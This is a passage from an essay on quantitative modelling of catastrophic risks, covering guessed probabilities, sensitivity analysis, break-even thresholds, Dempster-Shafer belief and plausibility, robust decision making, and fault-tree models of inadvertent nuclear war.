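Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining how something works, guiding data collection and finding the most important uncertainties. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes, although nobody can use it to predict the next one. He also praises simple models that are "fruitfully wrong", such as the Kermack-McKendrick equations for epidemics. In their simplest form, if each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R*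 of the population is immune. A health official who knows only that *R* is between 2 and 4 can therefore work out that this threshold is between 50% and 75%.

That model earned its reputation because epidemics are common and researchers could compare it with real ones. Epstein's examples of theories that came before the data could also be checked against observations. Maxwell's equations implied that radio waves exist, and physicists then looked for them and found them. Epstein gives no examples of elegant models that misled researchers, so it is hard to know how often a model that nobody can yet test turns out to be fruitful.

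### What a guess is worth

Scott Alexander defended invented numbers in a 2013 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He begins with someone who guesses that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down this month. Even if the true figure is 20%, that guess is much better than a random number between 0 and 100. But Alexander admits this proves little, because the serious alternative to an invented number is intuition.

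He argues that intuition often does worse, and his example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

Most doctors put it at about 80%. Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure. If she guesses 3%, the formula gives 20%. If she guesses 10%, which is ten times too high, it gives 48%, still much closer to the truth than 80%. A guess ten times too low gives 0.8%, which is wrong by about the same factor as the doctors' intuition. This fits Alexander's rule that using an invented number is more accurate than relying on intuition as long as the number is off by less than a factor of ten.

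The example favours Alexander, though, because the formula is a theorem and the doctor has to guess only one of its three inputs. In a model of a catastrophe that has never happened, most of the inputs may be guesses, and the modeller has also guessed the equation. One of his readers objected that multiplying ten or twenty such guesses could give a worse answer than a direct intuitive estimate. With twenty independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 30,000.

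Alexander recommends a made-up model as a second opinion, whose mistakes will at least differ from those of intuition. He does not want it to overrule common sense. He warns that someone who trusts the calculation completely could end up giving everything they own to a cult, because a large enough promised reward outweighs any small probability. Some of his readers wanted stricter conditions. One argued that people who invent numbers have a duty to vary them and see whether the conclusion changes. Another pointed out that listeners will assume "a 0.05 probability" came from a technical manual, but would not assume that about "a fairly small chance".

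Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that numbers help decision-makers rank scenarios and see which steps AI makes easier, and help modellers choose what to measure next and state how unsure they are. They add that none of this makes quantitative estimates more accurate than qualitative ones, and warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight.

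The defence therefore depends on four claims that could be true even if the model's output is far off: building a model makes people's beliefs consistent, exposes the assumption that decides the result, shows where research would be useful, and gives people something they can revise when evidence arrives.

### Four guesses that multiply to 5%

Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen this century. A modeller asks her to estimate the steps that would lead to one. She gives a 50% chance that some group tries to make such a pathogen, a 50% chance that it succeeds if it tries, a 40% chance that it releases the pathogen if it succeeds, and a 50% chance that a released pathogen spreads around the world. Multiplying the steps gives

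0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5%.

She probably would not have noticed the conflict with her 20% estimate if she had used words instead of numbers. Three steps that are "about as likely as not" and one that is "a bit less likely" sound compatible with a pandemic that is "unlikely but quite possible".

Her estimates for the steps may be too low, perhaps because she ignored the instruction to assume that the earlier steps had happened. A group that has made a pathogen is probably more determined than the average group that might try. Raising all four estimates by the same proportion, to 71%, 71%, 57% and 71%, would bring their product to 20%. Alternatively, her estimates for the steps may be right and the 20% too high, perhaps because she had never thought about how many things would have to go wrong. Both may also be right if her 20% includes accidents in laboratories that engineer pathogens for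 research, which none of the four steps covers. In that case, 15 of the 20 percentage points come from routes outside the model.

She cannot tell from the model which of these explanations is correct. A modeller who sets the "leak" term for missing routes to zero, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, has already ruled out the last one. But the contradiction gives her a reason to reconsider and a specific question to think about.

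She could also raise her estimates for the four steps until they multiply to 20%, then cite the model in support of her original opinion. Her beliefs would be consistent but no better founded than before. Researchers could test whether consistency improves accuracy by using questions with known answers. Some people would estimate both the total and the steps, then correct any conflict between them, while others would estimate only the total. If the first group ended up no closer to the truth, the exercise would have improved only the consistency of their beliefs. Someone who estimates only the steps and accepts the resulting total also can't benefit from correcting a conflict, because they have no separate estimate to compare it with.

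### The assumption that decides the result

Suppose the same person is fairly sure about three of the steps and puts each between 40% and 60%. She is much less sure whether a group that had made the pathogen would release it, and considers anything from 4% to 80% possible. Varying the first step alone moves the overall probability between 4% and 6%, while varying the release step alone moves it between 0.5% and 10%. She now knows that her estimate depends mostly on the motives of the people who might do this, and much less on the biology. Epstein doesn't see how anyone could do this kind of sensitivity analysis on a model that exists only in their head.

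The result holds only for the routes in the model. If laboratory accidents account for 15 percentage points, leaving them out changes the total by more than varying the release step across its whole range does. Varying the four steps would not reveal the omission. Pindyck made the same complaint about simulations of climate damage.

A good test of this claim would be to have several competent modellers work separately on the same question. If each found a different assumption to be decisive, the finding would mostly depend on who built the model. The claim would also be wrong if people changed their minds about the supposedly decisive assumption but not about the overall estimate.

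Murray and colleagues report one case that supports the claim. They compared damage estimates from human experts with estimates from an AI language model instructed to answer as various cybersecurity specialists. The estimates differed, and the written reasons given for them explained why. Those from the language model expressed more doubt that an AI system able to solve every task in a set of hacking contests would help much in a real attack. This is only one comparison, and the written reasons explained the difference at least as much as the numbers did.

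### Where research pays

Modellers can use the same kind of analysis to choose what to study. Murray and colleagues have to be selective because their method takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single model. They do not ask how much AI would raise any probability that is already above 85%. Even raising such a probability to 100% would increase the product by less than 18%. They also suggest looking for the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of the risk, and for the expert disagreement that most affects the result.

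A ranking of this kind depends on how accurately people have described their uncertainty. If the person in the pandemic example had been overconfident and given the release step a range of 35% to 45%, varying it would have moved the total only between 4.4% and 5.6%. The step that most needed study would then have ranked last. Even a very uncertain parameter is not worth studying if no feasible study would reduce the uncertainty or if the answer would not change any decision. Modellers can check whether it would change a decision by calculating the value of information.

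Defenders would have to give up the claim if projects chosen with the help of models narrowed estimates or changed decisions no more often than projects researchers chose by their own judgement. Epstein's example of Maxwell does not settle this, because physicists could look for radio waves and find them in a laboratory, while nobody can run an experiment that shows whether a terrorist group would release a pathogen.

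### Revising a model when evidence arrives

Numbers make some mistakes easier to detect. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage from cyberattacks and the damage does not change, something in the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This check works for cybercrime because attacks happen every day and cause financial losses that can be counted.

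Checking a model against what happens works badly for the total probability of something that has never happened. Suppose one model puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without the catastrophe have a probability of about 90% under the first model and 99% under the second. Someone who started out thinking the two models were equally likely to be right should raise the second from 50% to only about 52% after those ten years. Learning faster requires observing individual steps, such as how many groups try to acquire dangerous pathogens.

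Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are easier to check, because systems either reach a given level or don't. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had previously. Critics had attacked the group's earlier timeline model. The 2025 paper attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. Readers could therefore see which assumption had changed and argue about it, which would have been hard with a hunch. But modellers can also change an assumption because their opinion has changed, without any new observation.

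Epstein asks only that a scientific claim be falsifiable in principle, meaning that someone can describe an observation that would refute it. A model with twenty guessed inputs may meet that standard and still be almost impossible to refute, because the modeller can always adjust another input to keep the total unchanged. If modellers usually do this, the ability to revise a model has no practical value. They could guard against it by writing down beforehand which observation would change which input, and by how much.

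### When the written model has the wrong structure

More worryingly, a written model might make its users worse at noticing what it leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. Experts had suggested that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent using a worm (a program that spreads by itself) to attack self-driving vehicles. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified for the next twelve months, when novel attacks will probably be a small part of the risk. But an agency that kept using the model for five years would continue strengthening its defences against the older attacks.

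An assumption inside the equations can mislead in the same way. Touzet and colleagues describe a model that treats every phishing attempt, a fake message meant to trick someone into giving access, as an independent trial with the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 200 attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. If the attackers improve and each of the second hundred attempts has a 0.5% chance, the figure rises to 45%. An official who saw only the 18% figure would have little reason to suspect that the risk could be that high.

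Detailed scenarios carry a similar danger even when they contain few equations. *AI 2027* is one such scenario, a story about how AI might develop over the next few years. Eli Lifland, one of the people behind it, defends the approach in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely, because people can think it through. The story's timing roughly matched the lead author's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, although the team still considered the story's date close to the most likely one. A reader who took that date for his median would have been using a forecast he had already revised.

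Defenders can reply that the models in people's heads also have the wrong structure, and that nobody can correct them because they aren't written down. RAND's critics, for example, had written scenarios to compare. This reply is good when a model has competent critics, but much weaker when an official sees only the final number and has nobody else to examine the published assumptions. Without the model, that official would at least know they were relying on a hunch.

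### Arguments without numbers

A careful argument in words can also expose assumptions. Companies and regulators in several industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe and can be written without any probabilities. A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists conditions under which the argument would fail.

Touzet and colleagues consider safety cases a useful addition to risk models but a poor substitute for them. Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence, and the resulting argument can be convincing even though nobody has examined some of the ways the system could fail. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks safety cases would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe. The problem is what the writers are trying to prove,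 so adding numbers would not fix it, and Leveson's remedy does not require them. Murray and colleagues say that laying out the steps to a harm is valuable even before anyone quantifies them.

The nuclear industry shows what probabilities can add. Regulators require engineers to prove that a reactor would survive a fixed list of severe accidents, such as the break of a major coolant pipe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors, which had been hard to predict with such analyses. Event trees, diagrams that branch at each point where a safety system may work or fail, are much better suited to these sequences. An engineer can draw an event tree without numbers, but a full study may contain thousands of sequences, and engineers need at least rough probabilities to tell which matter most. The contradiction between 5% and 20% in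 the pandemic example would also be nearly impossible to find if the estimates were expressed only in words. But a well-written argument may expose assumptions almost as well as a model does.

The US Navy has gone furthest in keeping probabilities out of its safety decisions. Its SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, the programme accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, so it does not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification. Engineers can test a hull at a given pressure, but nobody has a comparable test for nuclear war or for losing control of AI. Even in submarine safety, analysts use probabilities where there is no past evidence. When they studied fires involving new lithium-ion batteries, they estimated how likely different scenarios were and used the results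 to suggest design changes.

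## The case for quantifying without relying on one probability

Analysts who distrust any single probability of a catastrophe can still use a model to find which probabilities would change a decision, or to look for an option that works under many different assumptions. These methods rely on the model's equations and most of its guessed inputs, but analysts don't have to defend one probability.

### How precise a probability has to be

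An insurer needs an accurate probability to set a premium, while a ministry setting priorities may need only a ranking. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that groups that want to coordinate their work can manage with even less. If they all accept the same upper or lower limit on the probability, even an extreme one, they may agree that a danger matters without agreeing on how likely it is. Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misapply figures made for another purpose, for instance by dividing up a budget using a number meant to draw attention to a problem.

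Ranking catastrophes by likelihood is not always enough, though. If one catastrophe is more likely than another but reducing its likelihood costs a hundred times as much, the ministry also needs to know how much more likely it is.

In 2020, the risk analyst Seth Baum replied to Beard and colleagues' survey of methods. In his summary of the reply, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he writes that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however large the risk is. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019), Baum gives the example of switching off the light when leaving a room, which saves money and very slightly reduces global warming.

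Few measures against nuclear war or an AI catastrophe are that cheap. Baum's harder cases involve trade-offs. Nuclear power plants replace fossil fuels but can help a country acquire nuclear weapons. Restricting AI might prevent a loss of control but would deprive society of many benefits, possibly including protection against other catastrophes. Baum thinks such decisions can require a quantitative analysis. Beard and colleagues agree and add that a set of possible futures is not enough to prioritize between risks.

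Even a trade-off may be possible to assess without estimating the probability of the catastrophe. One of Baum's cases is nuclear disarmament, which could make a major war less destructive but more likely. If disarmament would cut the harm from such a war to a tenth, it reduces the expected harm as long as it makes war less than ten times as likely. The yearly probability of war, which is the hardest number to estimate, cancels out. Only the two ratios matter, though people will argue about those too.

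Baum also noticed that the methods Beard and colleagues rated best for quality were the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) agreed but replied that researchers could easily improve on both quality and ease of use. Since better estimates take more work, it makes sense to find out first how good an estimate the decision needs.

### The break-even probability

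Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 10,000, both in millions of dollars. Like the pandemic programme that the minister turned down, it is worth its price only above a certain probability of the loss, which here is

*p* = 10 / 10,000 = 0.001.

The buyer therefore only has to judge whether the probability is above 1 in 1,000. Two experts who estimate it at 0.5% and 20% disagree by a factor of forty, but both estimates are high enough to justify buying the safeguard.

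The break-even probability also depends on assumptions. If the safeguard only halves the probability of the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 0.002. If instead the loss is 1,000 rather than 10,000, it rises to 0.01. People disagree about how to value human extinction, so they may disagree about its break-even probability as much as about its actual probability.

The method gives no clear answer when the plausible range includes values on both sides of break-even. Say the analyst's 90% interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.01. The safeguard costs 10 and saves an average of 1 at the bottom of that range and 100 at the top. If the analyst uses a lognormal distribution, the median is 0.001, which suggests that neither choice is better. But the mean is about 0.0027, so the average saving is 27 and the safeguard is worth buying. That result depends on the analyst's guess about the shape of the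 distribution.

Someone who refuses to choose a distribution could compare the worst outcome of each choice. Buying the safeguard wastes at most 9, while not buying it forgoes up to 90. This comparison favours buying, but only because the range extends to 0.01. If the range ended at 0.0015, not buying would forgo at most 5, and the same comparison would favour not buying. Before deciding, the buyer could also pay for a study that might narrow the range.

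Published ranges can be much wider than this one. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. A measure that would prevent such a war and costs a millionth of the damage each year is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs a thousandth, it is worth buying only if the yearly probability is above 0.1%, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

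Rowe and Beard report that policymakers tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or to conclude that they can ignore the risk because so little is known about it. They argue that a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention. This is reasonable for one risk but a poor rule for dividing attention among many. The less anyone knows about a danger, the higher its upper end tends to be, so the rule would favour the dangers with the worst evidence.

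### Bounds

A limit on a probability is often easier to defend than a best estimate. When a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the product can't exceed the smallest of them. In the earlier pandemic example, someone confident that a group with a pathogen would release it at most 4% of the time can conclude that this route has a probability of at most 4%, without estimating the other three steps.

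The total probability of a pandemic is at least as high as the probability of a pandemic from any one cause, so someone who accepts a 15% chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident must accept a total of at least 15%. This lower limit holds even if the modeller has overlooked other causes, but a single overlooked cause could push the total above an estimated upper limit. It is therefore usually easier to show that a danger is worth taking seriously than to show that it is negligible.

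The best-known use of bounding in AI forecasting concerns the date when AI could transform the economy. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train such a system. Her "biological anchors" forecast compared the computation required with several quantities from biology, ranging from what a human brain performs before adulthood to what all animal brains performed during evolution. These differ by many orders of magnitude, so the forecast is a weak basis for naming a year. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation where Cotra worked, argued in 2021 that the forecast was valuable because it bounded the date. If even the evolutionary amount of computation might become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that such AI is more than a century away. The argument makes the structural assumption that enough computation would produce such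 AI, and it puts no limit on the probability that the AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Recording ignorance separately

A probability of 25% can come from plenty of evidence or from almost none. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes distinguishing between these cases. The mathematics comes from a theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

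Lohn uses the example of a die with six faces, of which the player has seen only three. One of those has a star and two are blank. The player may want to know three different things about the next roll:

- Belief in a star is the share of faces known to have one, which is 1/6.
- Plausibility is the share of faces that could have one, which is 4/6, because the player can rule out only two.
- An estimate of the probability based on the visible faces is 1/3.

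Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them reflects the player's ignorance, and it would disappear if the player saw the other three faces.

Lohn represents an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is the certainty that it will not, and *I* is the expert's ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

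He applies this to a study in which people worried about AI gave a 25% probability of human extinction by 2100. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] produce that figure. An expert with the first set claims to know everything relevant and considers extinction fairly unlikely. An expert with the second has almost no evidence in either direction, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell these experts apart, even though the second might change their mind completely after one good study.

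The second probability, however, depends heavily on the formula. *C*/(*C* + *N*) leaves out ignorance and gives 25%, because the tiny amount of evidence is split one to three. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. For the first expert, both formulas give 25% because there is no ignorance to split. When ignorance is large, converting it into a probability requires an assumption as important as the choice of prior for an event that has never happened.

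A Bayesian could also object that a probability distribution can already express ignorance, since an expert with little evidence can spread it widely around 25%. Lohn replies that the expert must then choose a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve, and the evidence rarely justifies that choice. Beard and colleagues describe a similar technique in which the probabilities for and against an outcome need not add up to one. For example, evidence about how well humans adapt might support a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving. They found no good application of the technique to human extinction.

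### What two experts add up to

Belief and Plausibility were designed for combining indirect evidence. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the jury has an 80% Belief in the suspect's guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person. But somebody has to supply the 80%, and while in a courtroom it might come from what people know about the witness, no expert on human extinction has a record from which to calculate it.

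Lohn's own examples show how much the analyst's choices matter. Two invented experts put their confidence in a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% mean ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen, how reliable each expert is, and which rule to use to combine their estimates.

If the experts assign all their remaining weight to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. They conflict on the other 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. A third method, logarithmic pooling, suits experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, since neither adds new evidence.

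| How the analyst treats the experts | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
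| As above, and both used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, but Belief ranges from 3% to 32% and Plausibility from 4.2% to 100%. Lohn calls the variety of rules, and the strange results they sometimes give, an important shortcoming. He also expects these numbers to be about as hard to elicit as probabilities, and says better communication is a more important aim than accuracy.

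Belief and Plausibility don't always settle a decision. Lohn points out that the worried group could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which again gives 25%. For the safeguard with a break-even value of 0.001, Belief is half that value and Plausibility is almost a thousand times as high. An official who requires evidence of danger would refuse the safeguard, while one who requires evidence of safety would buy it. The numbers show that the officials disagree about the burden of proof, but not which of them is right. Plausibility is also 100% for any event about which nobody has evidence, whether an AI catastrophe or an alien invasion.

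Most of these problems do not undermine Lohn's practical advice. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. These questions take almost no effort to ask, and the answers are useful even if nobody combines them with a formula.

### Running a model under many assumptions

Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, developed a different answer while working on military simulations. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) tells an invented story in which American commanders commission a combat simulation to compare weapons. The simulation includes everything that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find small changes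 that reverse the outcome. The commanders eventually abandon the simulation and immediately start on its successor.

Bankes admits that this is an exaggerated worst case. He blames the failure on treating a model that nobody can check against reality as if it could predict. In exploratory modelling, each run shows what would follow if its assumptions were true. The analyst builds several simple models instead of one large one and varies their equations as well as their inputs. This partly answers Pindyck's objection that every run of a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same made-up equation. The analyst also doesn't need to say how probable each equation is.

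The aim is to argue for one policy over another. For example, an analyst can make every assumption as unfavourable to a policy as seems reasonable. If the policy still does better than the alternatives, the choice does not depend on the assumptions' exact values. The analyst can also look for the conditions under which spending money makes a difference, or for the worst outcome of each option. Bankes insists that the output of such a model has no meaning for policy until someone uses it in an argument that accounts for the model's limits.

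Robust decision making is a procedure for choosing an option that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever the future brings. Lempert and Popper, who use this method, worked at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) discuss how to apply such methods to sustainable development. They ask which actions today fit people's long-term interests instead of what the future will bring.

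Suppose the safeguard described earlier costs 10 but only halves the probability of losing 10,000, while a larger programme costs 60 and reduces that probability by 90%. The table gives each option's cost plus the average remaining loss for four possible values of the probability without protection.

| Option | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Safeguard | 10.5 | 15 | 60 | 260 |
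| Larger programme | 60.1 | 61 | 70 | 110 |

One way to measure robustness is regret, the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same column. Without the 5% column, the largest regret is 40 for doing nothing, 59.1 for the larger programme, and 9.5 for the safeguard. The safeguard is the best choice in only one of these three columns, but it is never far from the best, and this comparison doesn't require deciding which column is right.

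Another approach is to choose a policy that can change. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) suggest a safety valve for climate policy that ensures emissions fall but limits the cost. A government can adjust such a policy as it learns what cutting emissions costs. An adjustable policy helps less if the first clear sign that it is too weak is the catastrophe itself, although a government could adjust it in response to near misses or smaller accidents.

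### Who chooses the scenarios?

Adding the 5% column makes the larger programme the most robust option. Its worst regret is still 59.1, compared with 150 for the safeguard and 390 for doing nothing. The analyst did not have to assign a probability to the 5% scenario, but the result depended on including it.

Someone minimising the average cost would choose the larger programme over the safeguard only if the 5% scenario had at least a 19% chance of being correct, assuming the other three scenarios are equally likely. Under the regret rule, they would choose the larger programme even if that chance were one in a million. An analyst who wants to exclude such remote possibilities has to decide how remote is too remote, which is a judgement about probability.

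Choosing an option that does tolerably well in most scenarios makes a single extreme case less important. The safeguard would then win again, because it does well in three of the four columns. But "most" depends on how many scenarios of each kind the analyst includes. Adding five with probabilities above 5% would favour the larger programme, while adding five below 0.1% would favour doing nothing. Counting scenarios works like an unstated prior because it gives each one the same weight.

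The method's developers know about this problem. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) calls the choice of a finite sample from infinitely many possible models and cases the "central problem" of the method. It proposes validating the research strategy, including the set of models and how the analyst samples from it. This is an advantage over a single probability if the analyst publishes the full list of scenarios and others can add to it. A critic of the table above can propose another column and see whether the conclusion changes. But validating the strategy does not establish that the list includes the scenario that will happen.

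### Scenarios with a price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes expanding the list of scenarios systematically by combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting, which estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The proposal is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack. In one version, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind.

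In the proposed process, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the losses if it happened. The agency combines these estimates with what has happened in the meantime, publishes the result, and writes the next story. Each round produces estimates for an event that nobody had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent, and the stories to include the disaster's causes and the points at which someone could have prevented it.

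This would address a weakness of robust decision making, which can test a policy only against scenarios that somebody has proposed. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate only losses, which they can base on property values and medical costs. They have no comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so that estimate would still depend on expert judgement.

Detail also makes the probability harder to use. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. The number of cars and passengers helps an underwriter estimate the harm. But if a story has five such details, each with a one-in-ten chance given the ones before, the exact story has a probability of one in 100,000, even if some attack of that kind is certain. Somebody has to decide which wider class of attacks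 each story represents, and the classes must not overlap, or the total will count some attacks twice.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't remove the uncertainty about events nobody has imagined. Ecologists have a method that might at least indicate how many are missing. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose two teams independently write twenty scenarios each, and ten appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the teams have found thirty. The true number is probably higher, because scenarios that come easily to one team are likely to occur to the other as well.

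## Whether any conclusion survives a change of assumptions

Anyone who has a model and its inputs can change the guesses within reason and see which conclusions stay the same. If none do, the conclusions came from the guesses, and the critics are right about that model. If a ranking of dangers or remedies holds under very different guesses, it tells users something that doesn't depend on whose judgement supplied the inputs. The larger disagreement therefore depends on whether any conclusions hold. Models of nuclear war are good candidates for this test because a few researchers have published theirs in enough detail for others to rework them.

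### From a false alarm to a launch

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to start a nuclear war because its leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response.

They drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where any one of several events would be enough, they added the yearly rates. Where several things all had to happen, they multiplied the rate of alarms by the probability of each further condition. Each route to war therefore contributes

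launches per year = alarms per year × P(alarm reaches the leaders) × P(leaders launch).

The US warning system has three levels of alarm. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, picks up a possible missile, duty officers confer and look into it. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they are then highly confident in the warning, they brief the president, who has only minutes to decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works in much the same way.

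The records for the two lower levels are old. From 1977 to 1983, the US system produced between 43 and 255 first-level alarms a year. It produced two second-level alarms in each of three years and none in the other four. Nobody knows of a third-level alarm in the United States, but Barrett and colleagues knew of one in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile launched from an American submarine. Because the US has not released alarm figures since the mid-1980s, they applied the old rates to both countries for 1975 to 2012.

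They had almost no data for the last step, the decision to launch, because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm. For calm periods, they started with the Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updated it with the one case in which a leader faced such an alarm and did not launch. The formula for events that have never happened then gives an average launch probability of 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or 33%. They had no cases from crises, so there they kept the prior, which averages 50%.

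The model defines a crisis as something like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It assumes that the yearly chance of one is up to 6%, with 2% most likely, and that it lasts 13 to 30 days. Officers apply looser rules in a crisis and may treat a first-level alarm that they can't explain in time as a second-level one. If explaining an alarm takes *y* minutes on average, the chance that it is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*). An apparent attack by land-based missiles might leave Russian leaders 16 minutes. If *y* is 3.5, only 1% of alarms are still unexplained by then. An apparent attack from a submarine near the coast leaves them a minute at most, when at least 75% are still unexplained.

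Analysts disagree about whether a leader would believe such a warning in peacetime, so Barrett and colleagues ran two cases. In "Danger Calm", leaders might launch in calm periods as well as in crises, and the yearly probability of inadvertent war has a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9%, and a 90% interval of 0.02% to 7%. In "Safe Calm", leaders would launch only in a crisis, and the probability has a mean of 1%, a median of 0.3%, and a 90% interval of 0.001% to 5%. The wider range of 0.001% to 7% that Rowe and Beard cite seems to combine the bottom of the Safe Calm interval with the top of the Danger Calm interval.

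Even these intervals depend on the choice of prior, so the estimated size of the risk does not survive a change of assumptions. With the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the average launch probability would be 0.5% in calm periods and 1% in crises, and the Danger Calm mean would fall from 2% to less than 0.04%. Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years without an inadvertent war, but those years rule out only a yearly probability above 8%, so they can't show which of the two means is closer to the truth.

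### Which rankings held

Comparisons can hold up better than estimates of the risk itself when assumptions change. The launch probability multiplies every route to war, so it nearly cancels out of a comparison, as the probability of war did in the disarmament example. A model that is useless for measuring a risk can therefore still help people compare ways of reducing it.

Barrett and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the risk of inadvertent war. A country could keep its missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give that country's leaders more time to examine an alarm. Or, as the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig had suggested, it could lower the alert level of its own forces half the time without letting the other side detect when. The table shows the median yearly probability of inadvertent war. The last row is based on their remark that taking forces off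 alert throughout calm periods would turn Danger Calm into Safe Calm; they did not run the model for it.

| Remedy | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
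| Both countries stay off alert in calm periods only | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first five rows rank in the same order in both cases. Moving submarines helps more than lowering the alert level for half the time, whether one country acts or both do. But the last remedy changes rank. It works as well as moving all the submarines if leaders might launch in calm periods, but achieves nothing if they never would, because all the danger then lies in crises. A government considering this remedy has to form a view on how leaders behave in peacetime, which it cannot get from the model.

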